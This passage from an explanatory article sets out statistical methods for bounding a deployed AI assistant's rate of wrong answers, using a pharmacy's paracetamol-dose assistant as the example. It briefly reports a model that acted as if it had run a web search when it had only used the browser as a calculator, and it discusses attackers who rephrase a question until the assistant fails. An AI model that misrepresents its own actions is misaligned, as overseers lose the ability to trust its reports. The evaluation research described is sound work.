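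PPI++ also breaks down when the human-labelled set contains no failures. The version that Feng and colleagues tested then sets λ to zero and estimates a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, so the assistant passes. With 100 human labels and a threshold of 1%, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly 1% has a 37% chance of producing no failures in the labelled set, so the chance of falsely accepting it is at least that high.

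A tester might add extra failures to the calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this biases PPI, which assumes the same share of failures in the calibration and test sets. If half of the pharmacy's calibration answers were failures, plain PPI would on average estimate a failure rate of 11.8% for an assistant that fails 1% of the time. Correcting with the judge's TPR and FPR avoids this bias, provided that those rates are the same in both sets.

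Lee and colleagues also compare the variance of their corrected estimate with that of an estimate from human labels alone. For the corrected estimate to have lower variance, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least 85% accurate when half of the answers are failures, and about 99% accurate when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

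### Finding failures to measure the TPR

If people recheck the judge's flags by hand, the pharmacy only needs to know the judge's true positive rate (TPR). If a judge flags 59 out of 59 failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its TPR is above 95%. But an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time produces 59 failures in about 59,000 answers. People would have to read all of those answers to find the failures, because the judge would leave out the ones it misses.

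The alternative is to plant failures by writing wrong answers or altering good ones, but these may be easier to spot than real failures. "You can take 12 tablets a day" is an obvious mistake, but a real failure might be "two 500 mg tablets, up to six times a day", which comes to 6 grams without mentioning a total. Suppose the pharmacy concludes from planted failures that the TPR is 95%, and so collects 314 answers. If the judge catches only 70% of real failures, an assistant that fails 1% of the time passes with probability 0.993³¹⁴, or 11%, instead of 5%.

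*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) tested judges on planted failures. In one experiment, a language model edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that the agent in each broke a rule, and people corrected 14 of these edits to make them more realistic and accurate. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Sixteen cases are too few for an acceptance test, since catching 14 of them shows with 95% confidence only that a judge's true positive rate (TPR) is at least about 66%.

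The pharmacy could also collect real failures from a weaker assistant, but the judge's true and false positive rates on that assistant's answers may not apply to the pharmacy's own. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to difficult biology questions. The difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, one comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A supplier's update to the assistant could therefore make an old calibration misleading.

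Failures from the developers' practice runs of the same assistant are probably the most useful, as long as people found them without the judge's help. The pharmacy can add planted failures that imitate these.

### Judges whose errors depend on the wording

A judge may also catch failures more easily under some wordings than others. Let t(w) be its TPR for answers to wording w. The TPR that matters for the test weights each wording by the failures it produces:

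TPR = Σ D(w) f(w) t(w) / Σ D(w) f(w).

In the earlier example of three wordings, the hurried one ("paracetamol whats the most an adult can have in 24 hrs") makes up 20% of draws but produces 75% of the failures. Suppose the judge catches 95% of failures under the other two wordings and 60% under this one. Its overall TPR is then 69%. If the pharmacy planted failures in proportion to how often each wording comes up, it would measure a TPR of 88%.

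The test remains valid when t(w) varies, because each newly drawn answer still has the same overall chance of being flagged, but the calibration may be wrong. A cautious tester can sort the wordings into groups, such as formal, hurried and misspelled questions, plant failures in each, and use the lowest of the groups' lower bounds on the TPR. The tester need not divide the permitted error among the groups. The overall TPR is at least that of the worst group, so the lowest bound can exceed the overall TPR only if the worst group's bound exceeds that group's TPR. Shen and colleagues instead group answers by the judge's confidence and estimate separate rates for each group, which reduced squared error by up to about 30%.

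The pharmacy can also hide most of the question's wording from the judge. Its failure rule depends only on the answer and on whether the question mentions 500 mg tablets, which a short program can check. The answer's style can still affect the judge. In one kind of test, Dev and colleagues changed only blank lines, spaces and indentation. On two of three benchmarks, judges' average scores were lower on this kind of test than on any other, though each test had only ten examples.

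The wording of the judge's prompt matters too. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, by a different team also led by a Feng, reported the earlier finding that a temperature of 0 made a judge more consistent between calls but more dependent on its prompt. Feng and colleagues confirmed this on 320 new items with two models. The TPR therefore applies only to a particular judge, prompt and temperature, and the pharmacy should fix all three before calibration. It also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts, since 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs on one benchmark in the same study were invalid. Sending answers with unreadable verdicts to the pharmacist is safer than counting them as passes.

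### Splitting the 5%

The pharmacy's claim can now be wrong for two reasons: the judge may be worse than its calibration suggested, or the test may have drawn unusually few failures. To keep the total risk at 5%, the pharmacy divides this allowance between the two. It computes a lower confidence bound L on the TPR with one part, and an upper bound U on the rate of confirmed failures with the other. Unless one of the bounds is wrong,

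p ≤ U / L.

As with the Bonferroni correction, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the two parts.

Suppose the judge flags all 100 failures in a calibration set. With 1% of the allowance for the TPR, the lower bound is 0.01^(1/100), or 95.5%. The pharmacy must then show that fewer than 0.955% of answers are confirmed failures, using the remaining 4%. That takes ln(0.04) / ln(1 − 0.00955), or 336 answers without a confirmed failure. Other splits give:

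| Allowance for the TPR | Allowance for the failure rate | Lower bound on the TPR | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 96.4% | 381 |
| 1% | 4% | 95.5% | 336 |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 94.8% | 326 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 93.3% | 322 |

An equal split is wasteful here because 100 successes are enough to estimate the TPR well, even at very high confidence. The pharmacy has to choose the split before it sees the calibration results.

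If the judge caught only 80 of the 100 failures, the lower bound on its TPR with a 1% allowance would be about 69%, and the test would need 465 answers, compared with 373 if the TPR were known to be exactly 80%. The extra 92 answers account for the uncertainty in estimating the TPR from 100 cases.

Without the recheck, the pharmacy would have to split the 5% three ways and add a lower bound F on the FPR. The bound on the failure rate would then be (U − F) / (L − F), with U now an upper bound on the flagged rate.

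At a 1% threshold, the judge saves little work, because people can read the 299 answers themselves and preparing 100 calibration failures takes a large part of the effort of reading them. At 0.1%, the same calibration leads to a test of about 3,370 answers. With an FPR of 2%, the pharmacist reads about 67 of them, plus the 100 calibration failures, instead of the 2,995 answers required without the judge.

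## When users word requests differently from the test

The bounds calculated so far apply only to wordings that the pharmacy's generator produces, and customers may type others. Another 3,000 wordings from the same generator, all answered correctly, would lower the bound to about 0.1% but would add no evidence about messages the generator never produces. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not correct an unrepresentative picture of use.

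That picture is the operational profile mentioned earlier. For language models, Zhao splits this profile into how often users make each request and how a given group of users words it. The pharmacy has only one request, so it needs only the wording part.

The profile can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model does. In an experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of users' questions were of the first kind and 10% of the second, 87% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, 59% would be correct.

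The profile also determines which faults matter. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Similarly, a list of failing wordings is hard to interpret without knowing how often customers type them.

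### Three assumptions that carry a bound over

Let D(w) be the probability of wording w in the test and C(w) its probability among customers. The test has shown that the average failure rate, Σ D(w) f(w), is at most u. To bound the customers' rate, Σ C(w) f(w), the pharmacy needs an assumption about how C and D are related.

One possible assumption limits the *total variation distance*, r. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of wordings. To calculate it, take the wordings that are more common among customers and add up the differences C(w) − D(w). In the earlier example, the test drew three wordings with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If customers use them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, only the first is more common among customers, so r is 20%. Since every f(w) lies between 0 and 1,

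Σ [C(w) − D(w)] f(w) ≤ r,

and the customers' failure rate is at most u + r.

ER-AUDIT's third theorem, by Wang and colleagues, limits how far the share of sound wordings can fall when users word requests differently from the test. If at least a share L of wordings is sound under every tested generator, then at least a share L − r is sound under any distribution within distance r of a mixture of those generators. The audit does not estimate r, so the tester has to justify a value separately.

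It is much easier to show that r is large than that it is small. If 15% of customers' messages contain typos and only 1% of test wordings do, r is at least 14%. To show that r is small, the tester would have to rule out such a difference for every set of wordings, which is hard because two samples of free text may share hardly any exact wordings.

Another option is to assume that no wording is more than W times as common among customers as in the test. Then C(w) ≤ W × D(w) for every wording w, and the customers' failure rate is at most W × u. With W = 3, the pharmacy would have to show a test failure rate below 0.33%, which takes 898 answers without a failure. Unlike u + r, this bound approaches zero as a failure-free test grows. But if customers use even one wording that the generator cannot produce, no finite W satisfies the assumption.

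The tester can separately account for wordings the generator cannot produce. Suppose a share e of customers' messages use such wordings, and the rest follow the test distribution. The test provides no evidence about those messages, so a cautious tester counts them all as failures. The customers' failure rate is then at most (1 − e)u + e, where u is the test's upper bound on the failure rate.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues derive this term for software that recognises stop signs in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). Their system is meant for German roads, but a car may cross into France, or the signs may change. They set a target of 0.2% for missed signs and estimate that 0.05% of uses will fall outside the intended conditions, so the test has to show a miss rate below about 0.15%. They note that statistics alone usually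 cannot supply the 0.05% figure, so experts have to contribute a pessimistic estimate.

For a test bound of u = 0.5%, the three assumptions give:

| Assumption | Bound for customers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The total variation distance is at most r = 2% | u + r | 2.5% |
| No wording is more than W = 3 times as common among customers | W × u | 1.5% |
| A share e = 2% is out of reach, and the rest matches the test | (1 − e)u + e | 2.49% |

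If r or e is 2%, the test can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%, even if u is zero. For example, an assistant could answer every wording from the generator correctly but always fail on the 2% of customers' messages that the generator never writes. Then r and e would both be 2%, and the assistant would pass a test of any length while failing on exactly 2% of customers' messages. To claim a lower rate, the pharmacy needs evidence about the messages the generator never writes.

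### Typos compared with tidy paraphrases

Model-written paraphrases may differ from real messages in ways that matter. *Brittlebench*, a project from Meta revised in October 2026, changed benchmark questions in four ways:

- Word-level changes were typos, missing common words, merged or split words, and extra spaces.
- Padding put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt.
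- Augmentation added a persona, an emotional phrase or a paraphrase alongside the question.
- Paraphrasing had GPT-4o replace words, change the sentence structure or reword the question freely.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, they reported the drop in accuracy from the most harmful one, in percentage points:

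| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Six open models | 7.1 to 9.4 | 5.4 to 21.6 | 0.8 to 14.8 | 0 to 1.2 |

The word-level drops are unlikely to be due to changes in meaning. A GPT-5 judge rated 99.8% of 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes as keeping the information needed to answer. On a smaller set, its ratings matched those of human experts 94% of the time.

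The researchers offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrasing. Models may handle freer rewording better than damaged text. Alternatively, the paraphrasing model may make questions easier by standardising the language or writing text that models handle more easily. If the second explanation is right, a pharmacy that tests only with model-written wordings will underestimate how often its model fails.

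Claude's 6.5-point drop came from runs of extra spaces, while typos alone lowered its score by 4.3 points. By default, each word had a 50% chance of typos, and each character in such a word had a 50% chance of an error, which is far worse than most people's typing. For Claude, the 95% interval for the word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points, well above the 0 to 1.5 for paraphrasing. GPT-5's intervals overlap widely, at 4.1 to 17.2 points for the word-level drop and 0.7 to 12.4 for paraphrasing. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and both companies have since released newer models.

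*Brittlebench* also divides the variance in correctness into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to changes in a question's form:

Var(Y) = Var(average correctness of each question) + average(variance within each question).

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of variance within questions was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because the researchers ran each version of a question only once, this share also includes any randomness in the answers, so it is an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. Harsher changes would have raised it. The share also does not measure how often a model fails. With a single request, all the variance lies within one question, so the share would be 100% for both an excellent assistant and a terrible one.

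Some effects depend on the task. When the researchers damaged words in programming problems, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. Models copied the broken words into their code, where one misplaced space can stop a program from running. A misspelled question about paracetamol doesn't break the answer in this way, so the pharmacy has to test its own assistant on misspelled messages.

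### Taking wordings from real users

A language model told to act as a customer may also be too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulations created an "easy mode" that inflated success rates. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, attributes this to simulated users being too polite and forgiving. It also reports that assistants scored substantially lower with simulators trained on real conversations.

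The most direct remedy is to draw test wordings from what users have typed, with their consent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast the rate after release.

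Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, which gives a rough idea of how much a failure rate can change when users' conversations change between two releases.

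Old public logs work less well when people's use of models has changed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure linked to tool use and longer tasks, both of which are rare in its mostly short chats. The pharmacy could still use WildChat to see how people type questions about medicines and to find the kinds of message the generator lacks.

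Requiring consent also leaves some users' wording out of the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who consented, and excluded business accounts and chats with attached files. If 30% of the pharmacy's customers refuse, a strict tester would have to set e at 30%, which would make the bound useless. The pharmacy will probably have to assume that people who refuse word their questions much like those who agree, and state that assumption in its report.

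### Weighting by type of message

If the pharmacy knows roughly how its customers type, it can sort messages into types, or *strata*, and measure each one. Suppose 85% of customers' messages are clean and fail 0.2% of the time, and 15% contain typos and fail 4% of the time. The customers' failure rate is

0.85 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 4% = 0.77%.

A test with only clean wordings would have estimated 0.2%. A test with equal numbers of each type would have estimated 2.1% without weighting, because it would have contained far too many typos.

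To form a confidence bound, the tester computes an upper bound for each type and weights the bounds in the same way. Suppose 2 of 1,000 clean messages fail and 40 of 1,000 with typos. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, each bound gets 2.5%. The exact bounds are 0.72% and 5.4%, and the combined bound is

0.85 × 0.72% + 0.15 × 5.4% = 1.42%.

So the estimate is below 1%, but the test does not support the claim.

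This method is cautious because it allows for both samples understating their failure rates at once. If the pharmacy knows the shares beforehand, it can have the generator add typos to 15% of its wordings and use the ordinary binomial bound. With 2,000 such wordings and 15 failures, the bound is about 1.15%. Separate samples are more useful when the shares are uncertain or likely to change, because the tester can apply new weights without rerunning the test. At the rates in this example, the customers' failure rate exceeds 1% when more than 21% of messages contain typos.

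Weighting works only if the tested messages of each type resemble the messages customers send. For instance, if the pharmacy used the default typos from *Brittlebench*, it would probably overestimate the 4%.

A tester can use the same idea to oversample messages that seem likely to fail, then weight each result by C(w)/D(w). Zhao calls this importance sampling. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compares seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labelled reviews from a set of 50,000, simple random sampling found about 22 errors, and a method that favoured reviews on which the model was unsure found about 79. But simple random sampling was among the best at estimating accuracy, and the stratified method did worse than most. Methods that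 find many failures are useful to developers, but they do not necessarily give the pharmacy a tighter bound.

### Long conversations, languages and time

The pharmacy's claim covers only questions that open a chat. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models performed an average of 39% worse across six tasks when a task's details arrived over several messages than when they came all at once. The models tended to guess early and then rely on their guesses.

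Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations than on single messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute this drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, and reduced it by rewriting users' messages as explicit instructions. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead trained small models to recover 92 to 100% of their single-message performance, and report that even leading models show the drop.

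A question about paracetamol fits in one message, so the drop may be much smaller. But if 10% of dose questions arrive mid-chat, a test that uses only new chats leaves e at 10%. The pharmacy could collect real or realistic openings and test the next answer, as Williams and colleagues did, or have its software send every dose question to the model in a new chat.

An average failure rate can also hide unfairness to speakers of a particular language or dialect. If 3% of customers write in Polish and the assistant fails 20% of the time for them, they add only 0.6 percentage points to the average. The pharmacy could then meet its 1% claim while giving one Polish speaker in five a dangerous answer. As with the twenty dose questions, the solution is to make and test a separate claim for each language. Simulated users may not help here because, according to the survey, they imitate some demographic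 and dialect groups better than others.

The way people write also varies over time and between places. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English messages in WildChat using a similarity score, where values near 0 mean a large difference. The score averaged 0.54 between messages from different periods and 0.05 between messages from different places, such as California and Tokyo.

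The study trained small models on one group's messages and compared them head-to-head with models trained on messages from the group being tested. Its headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched models lost, not a fall in accuracy. The result is good evidence that messages differ between groups, but little evidence of how often a large commercial model would get a dose wrong.

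A claim about customers should therefore state how long it holds and which changes require a new assessment, as Zhao recommends. Zhao also recommends light monitoring in between. The pharmacy could check every month what share of questions contain typos, come in each language or arrive mid-chat, and repeat the test if these shares move far from those it assumed.

### People who look for a failing wording

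All of this assumes that customers just want an answer. Someone who wants the assistant to fail will keep changing the question until it does. Even with random wordings and a failure rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and a person who learns from each attempt needs fewer attempts.

An average over a fixed distribution is the wrong measure for such a person, because once they find a wording that always fails, they can send it every time. If the generator draws that wording once in 10,000 times, W is 10,000, and even a test bound of 0.01% allows a failure rate of 100%.

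Zhao, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, both treat this as a security problem that needs its own analysis of who might attack and how. A suitable measure would be the share of skilled attackers who succeed within a given number of attempts. The two problems can also overlap. If someone posts a failing question online and others copy it, a wording almost unknown during the test becomes common among ordinary customers.

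### The pharmacy's bound for its customers

The 299-answer test gives a bound of 0.997%, which leaves almost no room for customers to word their requests differently from the test. The pharmacy therefore runs a larger test with 1,000 wordings, some of them hurried or misspelled. Pharmacists read all the answers and find no failures.

It also holds a trial in one shop, where a pharmacist checks every answer before the customer sees it. The assistant handles only typed English questions that open a chat, and staff take the rest. To protect privacy, the pharmacy does not store the messages. The pharmacist notes the type of each message that asks for the maximum dose, and whether the generator could have produced something like it. After 1,000 such messages, all of them within reach, the shares are:

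| Type of message | Share of the test | Share of customers' messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question without typos | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Short or hurried, without typos | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| With typos | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |

If customers' messages of each type resemble the test's, W is 1.2. The pharmacy gives half of its 5% risk of error to the test and half to the estimate of e. A thousand successes out of a thousand then give the same bound, 0.37%, for both u and e. The customers' failure rate is at most

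(1 − e) × W × u + e = 0.9963 × 1.2 × 0.37% + 0.37% = 0.81%.

The pharmacy can now make its 1% claim about customers who write like those in the trial. The total stays below 1% for any W up to 1.7, so the claim can hold even if the shares are somewhat wrong. Unfamiliar messages affect the total much more. If two of the 1,000 messages had been out of reach, the bound on e would have been 0.72% and the total 1.16%.

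If customers had allowed the pharmacy to keep their messages, it could have run the assistant on those 1,000 directly. With no failures, the bound would have been 0.30%, and the pharmacy would not have needed W or e. One advantage of the tally, however, is that when the supplier updates the model, the pharmacy has to repeat the test but can keep using the same tally for as long as its customers write in the same way.

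## Failures too rare to appear in the test

For a million requests, the pharmacy set a limit of one wrong answer in 100,000, based on its assumptions about harm. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that an assistant meets this limit takes about 300,000 answers without a failure. Generating and judging them automatically costs about $6,000, at $0.02 each, but having two people check every wording would cost $150,000. If the automatic judge flagged 2% of good answers, the pharmacist would also have to read about 6,000 of them. An assistant that fails once in a million answers would have only a 74% chance of passing.

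Estimating such a rate takes even more answers than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth the size of the rate takes ten million answers.

Several groups have looked for methods that require less testing. Most of these methods estimate the failure rate, but the estimate can be too high or too low, and one gives a lower bound. The pharmacy needs an upper bound to accept the assistant, because it has to show that the failure rate is below the threshold.

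### Extending the tail from a smaller test

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk of a large deployment from a small test. For the paracetamol question, the worst-query risk is the highest failure rate of any wording used. They assume that this risk keeps growing with the number of queries in the same pattern as in the test.

They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a straight line at high scores:

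ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in n exceeds, where n is much larger than the number of queries in the test.

On such a line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one wording in 100 fails with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻³. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Two more tenfold increases in n shrink it to 2.25 and then to 1.69, so the forecast failure probability is 0.56% for the worst wording in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

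The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings for the worst query, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts that are too low this often cannot serve as 95% upper bounds, and they come without any margin of error.

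The method also needs a failure rate for every query in the test. To save work, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities. Without those probabilities, a tester has to collect many answers to each query. In a smaller experiment that did this, with 100 to 500 answers per query, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

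The forecast is reliable only if the rarest wordings follow the pattern of the ten worst ones in the test. Suppose one customer in 50,000 mentions having both 500 mg and 1 g tablets, and the assistant always answers these customers wrongly. A test with 1,000 wordings will almost certainly include none of them, so the fitted line will not reflect the problem.

### Testing the risky wordings more often

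A tester who knows which wordings are risky can use importance sampling, mentioned earlier, to draw them more often and then weight the results back. Suppose wordings that mention two tablet strengths make up 1% of the paraphrase distribution and fail 0.1% of the time, and all other wordings never fail. The average failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. The tester gives half of the test to the risky wordings:

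| Wordings | Share of the distribution | Share of the test | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tablet strengths | 1% | 50% | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

With 20,000 answers, the tester can expect ten failures, all among the risky wordings. The estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 0.001%, which matches the true failure rate. Without the extra risky wordings, the tester would need a million answers to expect ten failures, fifty times as many.

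Now suppose the assistant also gets every question in text-message shorthand wrong, and nobody has noticed this group. Such questions make up one draw in 20,000, so the true failure rate is 0.006%. There is a 60% chance that the 10,000 answers to "all other" wordings include none of them. The estimate then stays near 0.001%, one-sixth of the true rate, with a standard error of only about 0.0003%. If one such question does turn up, it adds 1.98 / 20,000 to the estimate, which rises to about 0.011%. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests would be correct, but most single tests would be badly wrong.

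This design needs more answers than plain random sampling if it has to allow for unnoticed groups. No wording is more than 1.98 times as common in the paraphrase distribution as in the test, so, by the argument used earlier for customers' wordings, the average failure rate is at most 1.98 times the rate in the test. Bringing this upper bound below 1 in 100,000 takes about 593,000 answers without a failure, nearly twice as many as plain random sampling needs.

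Choosing different wordings doesn't reduce the required number of answers below 300,000 either, unless the tester assumes something about where failures occur. An assistant might fail at the same rate, once in 100,000 answers, on every wording, and then its chance of giving n answers without a failure is the same whichever wordings the tester picks.

Real failures, however, can be heavily concentrated in versions that share a particular number. Kim and colleagues took templates of school mathematics problems and filled in different names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. In one template, which used a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, 86% of the failures of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came from versions with only one part water, because the model needlessly converted cups into teaspoons. In another, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from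 versions in which 2/7 of some golf balls were blue.

They find such patterns with the *cross-entropy method*. It starts by drawing every name and number equally often, then in each of ten rounds shifts the probabilities towards the values that appeared in failures. At the end, it mixes in 10 to 50% of the original distribution to keep any version from becoming so rare in the test that a single failure would get an enormous weight.

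The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Savings for all other combinations of model and template ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. In these figures, an answer counts as wrong only if the majority of several attempts was wrong, which removes chance errors and leaves the systematic ones. When the majority was taken over eight attempts instead of sixteen, the 156-fold saving shrank to about three-fold. The pharmacy's customers get answers from a single attempt, so the pharmacy's saving would probably be small.

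The researchers left out combinations with too few failures to study. For combinations with no failures in a million draws, they reported the ordinary binomial bound of 0.00053%. The method therefore reduces the computation needed to measure kinds of failure that the search has already found, but it offers no advantage for an assistant with no observed failures.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study one rare failure, answers that run on far too long, and approach it in steps. Their program draws random prompts and keeps those with the longest answers, say the top tenth. It then makes small changes to these prompts, rejects any change that brings the answer below the length cutoff for that tenth, and again selects the top tenth. Four such steps reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

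The search needs only the model's answers, and the researchers applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations. It creates prompts by using another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text, and the researchers say that its probabilities are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. The search also needs a graded score. Answer length provides one, but a dose is usually either right or wrong, so there are few near misses to guide the search towards a failure.

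### Making wrong answers more likely

A tester with access to the model can apply importance sampling to its answers. Suppose the model outputs the wrong answer "6 grams" once in 100,000 answers, and an altered version outputs it once in ten. Each "6 grams" from the altered version counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version contains about 100 failures, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

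In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the altered version by *activation steering*. They record the model's activations on harmful and on safe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. If the change is too strong, the altered model's failures hardly resemble the original's, and a few answers receive nearly all the weight. To prevent this, the researchers can blend the two models' token probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens.

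In a test of five models on 313 harmful requests, 1,000 altered answers per request gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers estimated the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. They left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

Another model also reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewording. A tester estimating the average failure rate would therefore need to draw a new wording for each altered answer.

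Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that developers have made rare by further training, known as fine-tuning. They compare the token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, and reverse the change. For each token,

ln p_α = ln p_before + α (ln p_before − ln p_after) + constant.

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values give a version that fails more often than either. ALE first scans values of α using only how far the token probabilities have moved, without judging any answers. It then collects about 1,000 answers at one value where failures are common and has a judge label them.

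The estimate assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line in α. The labelled answers give one point on the line. They also give its slope, which is the average rate at which the log-probability of each failed answer changes with α. In the researchers' main example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, which is 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.7, the estimate for that model would be

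(124 / 1,024) × e^(−5.5 × 1.7) ≈ 0.001%.

A long extrapolation magnifies errors in the slope. Here, a slope 10% too steep would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers used ALE to estimate 41 failure rates of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and compared the estimates with direct measurements based on up to hundreds of thousands of answers. The tasks were short pieces of code that could contain a security flaw. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

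They also applied importance sampling to the same labelled answers, and one result is a real example of the unnoticed group. The directly measured failure rate was 0.012%, but none of the failing programs counted in it appeared among the altered model's failures. The reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its confidence interval was narrow but far from the true rate, because it reflected only the kinds of failure in the sample. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high, but on another task it was eight times too low.

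*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only which answers the model finishes. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them seem to be heading for a mistake. The program copies these two until there are 50, which share their combined weight of 2%, and thins the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 98%. The model then continues all 100. Each answer that ends in failure adds its weight to the estimated failure rate, so a failure among the copies adds 0.04% instead of 1%.

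The program repeats this at several points in each answer. The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the partial answers, but a poor grouping can require more answers than direct sampling. In the main example, about one in 80,000 of a small model's stories was toxic. Grouping partial stories by the model's internal activations at first, and later by a toxicity score, required about half as many answers as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout required more than twice as many as direct sampling.

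Even with the better grouping, 40 runs of 14,336 answers gave estimates averaging 0.0013% with a standard deviation of 0.0020%, so a single run could be off severalfold. Grouping does let the tester change the failure rule afterwards and reuse the answers. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity, the better groupings stayed within about 3% of the direct measurement, while two methods that altered the model's probabilities gave estimates about 60% too low.

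All of these methods yield estimates:

| Method | Access needed | Reported saving | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
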